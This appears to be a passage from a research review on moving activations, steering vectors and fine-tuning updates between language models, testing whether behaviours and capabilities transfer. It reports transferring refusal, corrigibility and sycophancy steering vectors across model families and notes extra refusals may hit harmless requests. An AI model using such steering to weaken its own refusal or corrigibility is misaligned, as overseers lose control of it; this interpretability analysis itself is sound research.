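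Instructions about format, such as writing in capital letters, transferred weakly between the instruction-tuned versions of the same Gemma models. At best, transferred vectors worked as well as the recipient's own, and some others still improved on no steering. Transfer from the smaller model to the larger generally worked poorly. Chen and colleagues again suspect the maps' training text, OpenWebText, which lacks the special markers that separate turns in a chat. They computed these vectors at the last token of the prompt, close to those markers. Some instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples, so the original vectors were noisy.

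### An attempt to transfer reasoning

None of these tests involves a capability like multi-step reasoning. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tried to pass one model's intermediate reasoning to another. They ran Pythia-160M on 396 questions that require combining facts, mapped its activations at one layer to Pythia-410M, and let the larger model answer.

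The map did well on the usual measures. The mapped vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own, after scaling, and explained 88% of their variance. But when the mapped vectors replaced the larger model's own, the share of responses containing the right answer fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. Reinserting the larger model's own vectors by the same procedure changed nothing, so the procedure itself did not cause the drop. Adding a small amount of the mapped vector instead of replacing the original gave 9.3%, which is indistinguishable from no intervention.

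One cause was that Zhang and Xin had fitted the map to vectors scaled to length 1, so its outputs were about 80 times too short. Rescaling them raised accuracy to only 0.8%, close to the 0.5% achieved with mapped vectors from the wrong questions.

This could mean that reasoning depends on details that a map with a good average fit gets wrong. But Zhang and Xin did not test a narrow behaviour with the same map, and that behaviour might have transferred just as badly. The larger model could also barely do the task before the transfer, which left little reasoning to improve. The experiment is better evidence that a map should not be judged by its fit than that reasoning transfers worse than other behaviours.

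### Structural and semantic features

Chen and colleagues come closer to comparing different kinds of content within one transfer. They had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the grammar but completely change the meaning, so "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called an autoencoder feature structural if it was active on every version, and semantic otherwise. By this test, a feature for the last comma in a list is structural and a feature for food is semantic.

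Chen and colleagues then measured how closely each feature's contribution to the next-token scores in one model tracked its contribution in the other. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. They suggest that larger models use much of their extra width to represent increasingly specific meanings that have no counterpart in the smaller model.

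The study did not measure connectivity, so it is hard to say whether this result fits the prediction that connected components transfer worse. A feature that marks a noun after "the" probably affects many later computations, and a feature for geometry probably affects few. Judged by these effects, the better-connected features transferred more reliably, which is the opposite of the prediction. However, the hypothesis concerns what a component needs in order to work. The noun feature may need little more than the previous word, while recognising geometry may take several layers of processing. In that case, the result would fit the prediction.

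Another, simpler explanation, which Chen and colleagues mention for the Pythia and Gemma pairs, is that structural features are active more often and so account for more of the variance in the activations. A map that minimises squared error will reproduce them first, whatever they connect to. Burch and colleagues faced a similar problem with genes, and controlled for how heavily *E. coli* used each one. A comparable analysis of features would count each feature's inputs and compare only features that are active about equally often.

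One feature in GPT-2 small switches off an attention head by making the head attend to the marker at the start of the text. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature still switched off a head, but it also made a different head more active. A test that measured only the feature's original role would not detect this new interaction.

These experiments can't test whether connectivity matters more as the models grow further apart. Each pair joins two sizes of one model family with the same tokenizer, and the three pairs differ from each other in too many ways to be ranked by how far apart their models are.

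### Across families and architectures

Kotama and colleagues changed the architecture and kept most other things the same. They joined a Pythia model to RWKV, a recurrent network that carries a fixed-size summary from token to token, whereas a transformer looks back at all earlier tokens. Both models have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and they share a tokenizer and a pretraining corpus. They were joined with a small neural network instead of an affine map. This network translates through a shared space and serves all 32 layers.

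Five layers of Pythia followed by 27 of RWKV scored 62.2% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 69.2% on SciQ, another science test. RWKV alone scored 61.8% and 67.0%, and Pythia alone 65.3% and 81.0%. Chance is about 25%. When RWKV came first, the scores depended heavily on where the two models were joined. Five layers of RWKV followed by 27 of Pythia scored 59.6% and 70.9%, but 25 layers of RWKV followed by seven of Pythia scored only 47.0% and 51.1%.

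Some of this loss occurs even without changing models. When Kotama and colleagues sent Pythia's own activations through the translator and back into Pythia after five layers, its SciQ score fell from 81.0% to 74.8%. Comparing a join with this kind of control, rather than with the intact model, gives a better estimate of the loss from changing architecture, although the difference still includes any gap in ability between the two sets of early layers.

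The joined models did much worse on unfamiliar text. Kotama and colleagues had trained the translator on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. On held-out Alpaca text, the model that starts with five Pythia layers had a loss of 1.35, between RWKV's 1.23 and Pythia's 1.65. On Wikipedia articles its loss was 3.81, compared with 2.43 for RWKV and 2.79 for Pythia. Fitting an affine map to Wikipedia text reduced the loss to 3.08, so the translator's training data accounted for much of the apparent incompatibility. The same difficulty arose with Czech and Latvian.

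Joining models from different developers is harder, particularly if their tokenizers differ. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested 34 pairs that included Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models. They mapped only the final hidden state of one model, then used the other model's output matrix to choose the next token. Some pairs produced coherent text this way. Text quality correlated strongly (0.90) with how often the two tokenizers produced matching tokens.

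On 100 questions from MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% by itself and 68% when it used the output matrix of Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model that scored 22% by itself. Llama 3 8B fell from 58% to 48% when it used Qwen's output matrix. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the source model's ability limits the result, which is unsurprising because the source does nearly all the computing in this set-up. More importantly, they found that affine maps failed almost entirely at early and middle layers and worked only at the last one or two. Gorbett and Jana infer that the models share a way of representing outputs, but that this is not evidence of shared reasoning.

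Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, report more agreement at other depths. They mapped activations between seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in all 42 ordered pairs. Their method learns which layers correspond and builds each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of the other's layers. The mixtures usually drew on a band of neighbouring layers at a similar depth. Forcing each layer to have a single counterpart made the maps worse on every retrieval measure.

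For models of similar size, the learned mixtures scored 0.83 on one nearest-neighbour retrieval measure, compared with 0.73 when layers were paired by relative depth. If models spread the same processing over different layers, an ordinary stitch between single layers will miss some of it, and behaviours that depend on several layers could transfer worst.

These results don't flatly contradict those of Gorbett and Jana. Sudakov and colleagues mapped only the last token of each prompt, which avoids most tokenizer problems. Retrieval also measures whether a mapped vector is recognisable, not whether the other model can continue from it. However, they also transferred a probe that detects hallucinations and a steering intervention, with better results than the older mapping methods they compared.

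### Can a stitch join models that compute different things?

A successful join may not show that two models process information in the same way. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez et al., 2022) found that stitching could connect a late layer of one image classifier to a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy, which is surprising if the layers do different jobs.

Smith and colleagues made the objection much stronger by joining models they knew used different information. One classifier had learned to name background colours from images containing no digits, and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They trained a map from the first to the second, with each colour standing for a digit. The joined model was 100% accurate, even though its input images contained no digits. They also joined a digit classifier to itself and successfully trained the map so that a picture of a 7 was classified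 as an 8.

Some of the more surprising joins that Smith and colleagues tried worked only at certain depths. A classifier for ten kinds of photograph, joined to one for ten kinds of birdsong, reached 88% accuracy just before the last layer but 15% at the first block. Clustered random noise fed into an ImageNet classifier gave 5% accuracy at the first block and 100% in the later ones. Accuracy fell when they made the noise clusters less distinct, which supports their view that distinct clusters make such joins possible.

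A map between two models is easy to find when their vectors form only a few clusters. In a space of n dimensions, an affine map can send any n + 1 points in general position to any targets, so ten cluster centres in a space of several hundred dimensions put almost no constraint on it. A language model's vectors come from a huge variety of contexts, so if a map fits them on new text, the correspondence is much less likely to be an artefact of the fitting.

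Smith and colleagues also trained most of their maps to get the right final answer. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) argue that this training is the problem because it lets the map produce activations unlike any the second model normally has, as long as they lead to the right output. Their simplest check was to compare layers within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. Maps trained on the final answer passed for 64% of layers in one type of network and 24% in a vision transformer, while maps trained to match the activations directly passed every time. However, both methods were poor at finding the corresponding layers in separately trained vision transformers.

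Both Chen and colleagues and Sudakov and colleagues matched activations directly, so this criticism of training on the final answer doesn't apply to them. But direct matching doesn't remove the whole problem. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* tested it on a classifier that had learned to rely on a coloured pixel that revealed each image's class. Stitching this classifier to a normal one still produced high agreement in the deeper layers.

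The paper's solution is to check what each model ignores. The researchers start with random noise and adjust it until the first model represents it almost exactly as it represents a real photograph, though it may still look like noise to a person. They then fit the map using the second model's responses to these artificial images and test the joined model on real ones. The map should still work if both models ignore the same differences between images. Agreement fell to chance with the pixel-reliant classifier, while two normal classifiers that differed only in their random initialization remained much more compatible. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and applying the idea to text would require some substitute for adjusting pixels smoothly.

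Kotama and colleagues defend their join by noting that a plain affine map predicts about half the variance in the other model's activations on new text. In a separate check on their translator, randomly re-pairing the tokens made its predictions worse than guessing the average, so the correspondence holds token by token. They acknowledge that this correspondence might still reflect vocabulary, position or grammar rather than meaning.

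*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) found that straightforward stitching fails between large image models with different training data and objectives, but works if the map learns to reproduce the second model's final features. Training the map this way may make the join more useful, but may also give the map more room to compensate for real differences between the models.

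The language-steering results are stronger evidence of similarity between the models than a low loss is. Nobody trained the Gemma maps to make a model answer in German, yet the German direction from each model had almost the same effect in the other. The two directions must play similar roles, at least for choosing the language of a response. This doesn't show that the models produce German by the same internal steps.

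That distinction matters for the connectivity hypothesis, which attributes success to compatible parts, though an engineer who only wants the behaviour may not care about it. If the map itself produces part of the behaviour, a highly connected behaviour could appear to transfer well even when the models' parts aren't compatible. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes stitching from a network with random, untrained weights as a control, since any performance that remains can't come from anything the first network learned.

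## Moving steering vectors between models

To transfer a steering vector, the learned map between models needs to preserve only one direction, whereas in a stitched model it has to carry a whole computation. Steering vectors are therefore an easy way to test whether a particular behaviour transfers. Researchers have tried this with narrow behaviours such as cheerfulness and with gains in mathematical reasoning.

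### The procedure on a harmless behaviour

Suppose a researcher wants to make one chat model more cheerful using a vector from another. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, did this for happiness and ten other concepts. The procedure has six steps:

1. Compute the donor's vector v by subtracting its average activation on sad prompts from its average on happy ones.
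2. Run the same texts through both models and record each text's vector at its last token.
3. Fit a matrix P that turns the donor's vectors into the recipient's with the smallest squared error, as in stitching.
4. Multiply v by P.
5. Rescale the result and add it to the recipient's residual stream.
6. Test the recipient on new prompts, at several layers and strengths.

Let the donor have width 2 and the recipient width 3. Take v = (1, 0), and let P have the rows (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Then

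vP = 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

The donor represents happiness along a single coordinate, and the recipient spreads it over two.

Many maps also add a constant vector b. It makes no difference to a steering vector, because v is the difference between two activations h₁ and h₀, and the constant cancels:

(h₁P + b) − (h₀P + b) = (h₁ − h₀)P = vP

For instance, suppose the donor's activations average (3, 1) on happy prompts and (2, 1) on sad ones, and b is (5, 0, 2). The mapped averages are (6.8, 2.4, 3) and (6.2, 1.6, 3), and their difference is again (0.6, 0.8, 0). Mistakenly adding b to the mapped vector would give (5.6, 0.8, 2), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the correct answer.

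*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that mistakenly adds the map's constant to the steering vector. The transferred vectors still worked, perhaps because the constant was small compared with the rest of each vector.

The mapped vector needs rescaling because a least-squares map tends to shrink whatever it can't predict well. *The Master Key Hypothesis* sets the vector's strength relative to the recipient's activation h. It scales both to length 1, adds α times the vector to h, and then scales the result back to h's original length. If the two are perpendicular and α is 0.1, this turns the activation by about 6 degrees. The paper pairs layers by relative depth, so a layer halfway up the donor is matched with one halfway up the recipient.

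### Eleven concepts in three models

Huang and colleagues used chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and each model served as both donor and recipient. They tested seven of the concepts, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), with both two-choice and open-ended questions. They tested the other four, including happiness and fear, on open-ended text only.

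The researchers first fitted each map on the same texts that defined the concept. On the two-choice questions, the transferred vector scored within one percentage point of the recipient model's own vector in 37 of 42 comparisons.

The near-perfect agreement is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because it may come from the fitting procedure. If there are fewer texts than the donor has dimensions, and the donor's vectors are linearly independent, some matrix P reproduces the recipient's vectors exactly, even if the two models have nothing in common. The mapped vector vP is then the average difference between the recipient's activations on the two sets of texts, which is the recipient's own steering vector.

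Fitting the map on texts for a different concept avoids this problem. The table compares the two approaches for happiness. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the recipient's answers from 0 to 10.

| Recipient | Donor | No steering | Own vector | Map fitted on happiness | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Qwen2 | 5.56 | 8.52 | 9.16 | 6.34 |
| Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | 5.56 | 8.52 | 8.92 | 5.72 |
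| Qwen2 | Llama 2 | 3.82 | 7.04 | 7.32 | 3.88 |
| Qwen2 | Llama 3.1 | 3.82 | 7.04 | 7.66 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 2 | 5.51 | 8.74 | 9.34 | 6.68 |
| Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | 5.51 | 8.74 | 7.72 | 7.72 |

Average recovery is 1.08 with maps fitted on happiness. It falls to 0.42 when the maps are fitted on another concept, with individual values ranging from 0.02 to 1.12. So some of the happiness direction transfers through a map that was not fitted to it, but how much depends heavily on the pair of models.

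Corrigibility transferred better, with an average recovery of 0.79 on the two-choice questions when the map was fitted on another concept. This doesn't necessarily mean that corrigibility is the more modular of the two. Seven of the concepts share the two-choice format, so fitting a map on one of them uses prompts much like those for corrigibility. A choice between two given answers is also easier to influence than the tone of a whole response.

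The results for refusal depended on the type of test. In Llama 2, the probability of choosing the refusing answer rose from 74% to 89% with the model's own vector, and to 82% and 85% with vectors transferred from the other two models using maps fitted on another concept. In open-ended answers, however, each model's own refusal vector slightly lowered the refusal score, so there was no gain for a transferred vector to reproduce.

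Huang and colleagues report that maps fitted on another concept failed to beat the unsteered model in 17 of 216 cases. Their results table has only 108 cases, and in 22 of them the steered model did worse than the unsteered one. Most of the 22 involve open-ended scores, and many of the differences are small. In one larger failure, a vector meant to make Llama 2 favour immediate rewards lowered the probability of that choice from 75% to 65%.

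As a control, they replaced P with a random matrix. Most of the two-choice scores moved to around 50%, the level expected from random answers. Unless the vectors produced by the random matrix were the same length as those produced by P, they may simply have disrupted the model. The scores also measure only whether the concept appears in the output, so they would not detect a loss of fluency, though Huang and colleagues warn that very strong steering produces nonsense.

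All of this is elicitation, since chat models can already write cheerfully, accept correction and refuse.

### Maps from token vectors and ordinary text

Researchers can fit a map between two models without running any text through them. A model's output matrix contains one vector for each token in its vocabulary, so two models with the same tokenizer have a ready-made list of matching vectors. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map on 100,000 of these matching pairs.

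They used the map to steer Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B versions, for behaviours that included sycophancy, corrigibility and refusal. In the GPT-2 family, they subtracted transferred toxicity vectors to reduce toxic output on 1,199 prompts known to provoke it. They conclude that the vectors transfer, although each test stayed within one model family.

The method relies on the two models arranging their token vectors similarly. Lee and colleagues measured this by computing the similarity between every pair of tokens within each model, then correlating these similarities across models. Most pairs of Llama 3 and GPT-2 models had high correlations, but Gemma 2 models did not. Yet Chen and colleagues used a map fitted on activations to transfer the direction for answering in German between two Gemma 2 models almost perfectly. Token similarity is therefore a poor measure of how much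 models differ for at least some behaviours.

Bello and colleagues also moved vectors from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. They fitted their map between the models on ten million tokens of general text, so it was not tailored to any behaviour. The behaviours included writing in capital letters, writing in French and mentioning dogs. When steered with the dog vector, the 9B model continued the start of a sentence about religion by mentioning a dog-catcher and a life full of fleas.

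They then used a large set of two-choice questions to compare the transferred vectors with the 9B model's own. For most tasks, the two sets of scores correlated strongly across questions. But both sets came from the same model answering the same questions, so they would have correlated even if neither vector had any effect. Subtracting the unsteered score from each would have isolated the vectors' effects.

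### Between model families

Bello and colleagues left transfer between model families to future work and noted that another team had obtained mixed or negative results with affine maps. Kim and Han (2026) later obtained more encouraging results in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, using models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families.

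One method uses 300 ordinary prompts, called anchors, instead of a fitted map between models. It runs the anchors through every model and describes a direction by its cosine similarity to each anchor's activation, after subtracting the average activation. This turns any direction in any model into a list of 300 numbers, whatever the model's width. The method averages the lists from several donor models, then rebuilds the direction in the recipient as a sum of the recipient's own anchor activations, weighted by the averaged numbers.

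The rebuilt direction is only approximate. If the rows of the matrix A are a model's anchor activations, a direction v becomes the list Av, and rebuilding it in the same model gives AᵀAv. This generally differs from v because it gives more weight to the directions in which the anchors vary most. A behaviour that hardly varies among the anchors could transfer badly for this reason alone.

Kim and Han computed directions for ten contrasts. Between the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, the lists of numbers for the same contrast had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Between those models and Gemma, the average was 0.19, and some of Gemma's directions pointed the opposite way. Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise this agreement, so the 0.79 is probably somewhat inflated. Choosing layers this way also seems to use the recipient model's own examples of the behaviours, which the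 method is not supposed to need.

Adding the rebuilt refusal direction increased refusal rates by up to 46 percentage points on prompts from datasets that were not used to compute it. The model may have become more cautious or just less helpful, depending on how many of the extra refusals were of harmless requests. Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, also found that control over refusal transfers between model families.

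Kim and Han's ten contrasts include mathematics and scientific reasoning as well as refusal, so they appear to offer the side-by-side comparison needed to test the connectivity hypothesis. Kim and Han trained classifiers on some model families and applied them to another, scoring each classifier by how often it ranked a positive example above a negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Contrast | Average for Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi | Gemma |
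|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.94 | 0.56 |

The mathematics direction transfers better than the refusal direction, and loses less in the most distant family. But the table compares how well three kinds of prompt can be recognised across families, and provides little evidence about capabilities. The mathematics direction is the difference between school mathematics problems and exam questions on other subjects, so it captures a prompt's topic, and a model can recognise a mathematics problem without being able to solve it. Similarly, the refusal direction contrasts harmful prompts with benign ones, whether or not the model refused them.

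### Thinking step by step

*The Master Key Hypothesis* measures problem-solving. It gives a donor model the same questions with two prompts, one asking only for the answer and the other asking the model to think step by step. The average difference in activations is the paper's first kind of vector. The paper maps this vector into a recipient model that has been asked only for the answer, and checks whether the recipient gets more questions right.

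The map is simpler than an ordinary affine one. For each model, the method finds the k directions that account for most of the variation in its activations, then fits a k-by-k matrix between the two sets of directions. In most of the best runs, k was between 1 and 128, while the models have widths in the thousands.

The table shows some of the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The last column shows how the recipient does when simply asked to think step by step.

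| Recipient | Donor | Answer only | With donor's vector | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 14B | Qwen1.5 7B | 16.0% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | 3.0% | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Qwen1.5 14B | 3.0% | 60.5% | 66.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 13.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 10.0% | 63.4% | 53.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | 10.0% | 36.1% | 53.8% |
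| OLMo 2 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | 10.0% | 51.6% | 53.8% |

If the step-by-step prompt is used in place of the recipient's own vector, recovery in Gemma 2 9B is 0.90 from either donor. In OLMo 2 7B it is 0.95 from Qwen, between the values for the two OLMo donors. Moving the vector between families therefore caused no measurable loss. The comparison is not like for like, though, because the tests between families used a chat-tuned version of the donor for one side of the contrast, which may have produced a stronger vector.

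The Gemma results show that the vector elicits reasoning ability the receiving model already has. Gemma 2 2B solves only 13.3% of the problems even when it thinks step by step, yet its vector raises the 9B model to 60.1%, so that ability can't have come from the smaller model. In the opposite direction, the 9B model's vector adds less than four points to the score of the 2B model, which gains little from being prompted to write out its steps. The paper reaches the same conclusion and compares its method to prompting.

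The steering vector transfers a narrow behaviour, writing out the working before the answer. The recipient's answers became longer, and the longer answers were more often correct. The recipient already had the network of parts that does the arithmetic, and that network never had to fit with anything from the donor. The hypothesis predicts high recovery for a behaviour with so few connections, so this result fits it even though the benchmark measures a capability.

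### Gains from further training

The paper's second kind of vector is a harder test. It is the difference between a donor's instruction-tuned and base versions when both are asked to think step by step, so any improvement in the recipient has to come from something that prompt alone doesn't elicit.

The most impressive result is a vector from Qwen3 4B that raised the base version of Qwen3 14B from 61.1% to 71.3% on a set of exam mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned 14B model scored 67.8%, so recovery (the vector's gain divided by the gain from tuning) is about 1.5. However, the tuned 14B model is a strange standard, because it scored below the tuned 4B model (75.6%) and, on another of the four benchmarks, below its own base version. The tests cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of tuned models that reason at length.

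Recovery is more meaningful where tuning brings a large gain, as in the Gemma 3 family. On the same exam problems, the 4B model scored 15.5% before tuning and 62.0% after, and the best transferred vector brought the base model to 17.4%, a recovery of 0.04. The 12B model scored 33.1% before tuning and 76.7% after, and the best vector brought the base model to 33.7%, a recovery of 0.01. These base models apparently lacked something that tuning adds and that a vector from a sibling model can't provide.

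When vectors do improve performance in mathematics, much of the gain may come from how the answer begins. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, steered models started their answers with a narrower set of phrases, such as "To solve the". Sinii and colleagues examined this effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using vectors trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. The vector for the last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin with "To". Without steering, adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that vector's gain. Since the added word supplies no mathematical knowledge, this part of the gain must come from eliciting ability the model already had.

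Their transfer results suggest that even eliciting a behaviour depends on the recipient model. In all three groups of related models where they tried both directions, vectors transferred better from the base model to the instruction-tuned one than the reverse. Recovery was 0.94 against 0.38 in the smaller Qwen group, 0.55 against 0.36 in the larger one, and 0.74 against 0.28 for Llama. Within each group, the models have the same width and depth and needed no map between them, so a poor map can't explain the losses.

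Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate elicitation from installation directly. They paired each base model with a "thinking" model that a developer had trained from it to reason at length. Their method sorts the thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and trains a vector in the base model for each kind. The base model then writes the answer while the thinking model processes the same text. Wherever the two models predict different next tokens, a classifier uses the thinking model's activations to pick a kind of step, and the method adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

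The results depended on how the developer had trained the thinking model. For models trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed about 76% of the gap between base and thinking model. For models trained to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model, it closed 11%. The clearest comparison uses the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on GSM8K:

| Thinking model | Training | Base | Steered base | Thinking model | Recovery |
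|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 0.94 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 0.32 |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while training by imitation teaches it new ones. If so, steering could recover only the gains from reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that their method might simply be worse at finding vectors for models trained by imitation. The thinking model is also used throughout, so the steered base model is not reasoning entirely by itself.

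The controls are unusually thorough. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Random vectors of the same length made the base model worse, with recoveries of −28% and −13%. Real vectors for randomly chosen kinds of step recovered only 20% to 28%. Adding vectors at random positions gave recoveries of −8% in the smaller model and 28% in the larger.

None of these vectors came from an unrelated model, so this isn't a test of transfer between architectures. But it suggests that reasoning is harder to move than refusal in one way, which is that it depends on timing. Adding the same vector at every token can make a model refuse. Venhoff and colleagues needed several vectors, each added at the right moment, and a second model to choose the moments, to reproduce most of what a thinking model gained from its training. A single vector mapped from one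 model to another can't carry that timing.

### Layer, strength and tuning

Steering vectors are specific to the layer they were made for. Sinii and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer of a model, and most of them improved mathematics by similar amounts. When they followed the effect of an early vector through the network, it became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. They also found that two neighbouring layers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse than those around them, and traced this to a normalisation step in the layer above. Pairing layers by relative depth could select such a layer, and the vector would then seem not to transfer.

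Transfer is also sensitive to the other settings. *The Master Key Hypothesis* searched over the strength, the number of examples, the size of the map and the way of averaging, separately for each pair of models and each benchmark. For OLMo 2 7B with the 13B donor, the best map used a single direction on GSM8K and 128 on another benchmark. Across all pairs, the best strengths ranged from 0.05 to 0.5. With a very flexible map, Qwen1.5 14B answered English questions in Chinese, and with only four examples it wrote little more than a line of arithmetic.

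A search like this can find improvements by luck. The settings were chosen on separate questions, which reduces that risk, but the paper doesn't report what a random direction would achieve after the same search. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the jump from 3% to 60% in Gemma 2 9B, but a random-direction control would matter a good deal for gains of two or three points on harder mathematics.

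Some concepts are hard to steer even in the model their vectors came from. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 25 pairs of simple concepts in Gemma 2 2B. Steering shifted the probability of the intended answer by 0.198 for Europe against Asia, but by only 0.038 for plant against animal. Concepts that were easier to read from the activations with a linear method generally responded better to steering, although plant against animal was easier to read than Europe against Asia. This variation between concepts is another reason to report recovery and not just a raw score.

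The 0.42 for happiness cannot be compared with the 0.90 for step-by-step reasoning. Huang and colleagues set the steering strength by hand for happiness, while *The Master Key Hypothesis* searched for it systematically. The happiness figure is also relative to the recipient model's own vector, while the reasoning figure is relative to a prompt.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* allows a fairer comparison because it used one method for both of its vectors. Writing out the working transferred well from a smaller Gemma 2 model to a larger one (a recovery of 0.90), but the gains from instruction tuning hardly transferred from a smaller Gemma 3 model to a larger one (0.01). This difference is in the direction the connectivity hypothesis predicts, but the two tests used different generations of Gemma and different benchmarks. Elicitation also explains the difference at least as well as connectivity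 does, because the recipient in the first test could already reason in steps when asked, whereas no prompt in the study produced the gains from tuning.

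## Moving LoRA adapters between models

Steering usually adds the same vector to the residual stream whatever the input, while what a LoRA adapter adds depends on the input. An adapter can therefore store behaviours that need several adjustments at different moments, such as reasoning in steps, but it can also fail in more ways in a new model.

### What an adapter needs from its model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weight matrices. If W is one of these matrices, the fine-tuned model has W + ΔW, and ΔW has as many entries as W. LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update:

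ΔW = BA

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, ΔW has about 16.8 million entries. If the rank is 16, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns. Together they have about 131,000 entries, or 0.8% as many as ΔW.

When the layer receives an activation x, the adapter adds B(Ax) to the layer's output. A projects x onto 16 directions, and B maps the 16 results to the vector that is added. *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu et al., 2026) explains that training fits the adapter to one model's activations, and that a different model produces different activations.

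A rank-1 adapter in a model of width 2 might have the row A = (1, 0) and the column B = (0, 1). If x is (3, 5), then Ax is 3 and the adapter adds (0, 3). Another model might hold the same information with the two coordinates swapped, so that the same text gives (5, 3). The right addition would then be (3, 0), but the unchanged adapter adds (0, 5), so both the amount and the coordinate are wrong.

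Correcting this takes two maps. If S converts the recipient's inputs into the donor's coordinates, and T converts the donor's outputs into the recipient's, the translated update is

T ΔW S = (TB)(AS)

Transferring a steering vector requires only T, but transferring an adapter requires both S and T. An error in S changes when the adapter acts, and an error in T changes what it does. Adapters also usually modify several matrices in every layer, so errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones.

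### New versions of the same model

No map is needed between models that share the same coordinates. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, using Llama 3.0 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its instruction-tuned version and added the difference to the other base model. These differences are full-sized updates, not LoRA adapters, but they depend on the model's coordinates in the same way.

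The table shows how many percentage points each update added to a base model's score, first in the model it came from and then in the other version.

| Benchmark | 3.0 update in 3.0 | 3.0 update in 3.1 | 3.1 update in 3.1 | 3.1 update in 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 42.1 | 46.9 | 44.1 | 42.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.5 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 11.5 | 10.6 | 31.0 | 27.4 |
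| GPQA (advanced science) | 9.2 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| MMLU (general exam) | −1.8 | −1.7 | 6.1 | 3.3 |

On MATH, the 3.0 update added 11.5 points in its original model and 10.6 points in Llama 3.1, so nearly all of its gain transferred. Its recovery in Llama 3.1 is only 0.34 because that model's own tuning added 31.0 points. Recovery is misleading here because it is low due to a weaker update, even though the update transferred well.

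The two updates kept 95 to 111% of their original improvement in following instructions and 88 to 92% of their original improvement in mathematics. The connectivity hypothesis predicts a small difference in this direction between models this close, but with only two updates, the difference could easily be chance.

Transfer can fail even within one training run. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics problems. These are the GSM8K scores of the final checkpoint with each update:

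| Source of the update | Score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 65.5% | 0 |
| The final checkpoint itself | 75.5% | 1 |
| 6,000 steps earlier | 77.1% | 1.16 |
| End of the first training stage | 70.3% | 0.48 |
| 600,000 steps into the first stage | 17.3% | −4.8 |
| 300,000 steps into the first stage | 19.6% | −4.6 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two models are linearly connected, meaning that models on the straight line between their weights don't perform much worse. They also found that weaker models gain less from a transferred update. Adding the update from the end of the first stage to the preceding checkpoint raised its score by 5.6 points, while fine-tuning that checkpoint directly raised it by 31.3.

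Researchers can use a series like this to test whether connectivity matters more as models diverge, because its checkpoints differ by graded amounts. Lin and colleagues used it only for mathematics. Fine-tuning the same checkpoints on a narrow behaviour such as refusal would show whether that behaviour still transfers between checkpoints that are further apart.

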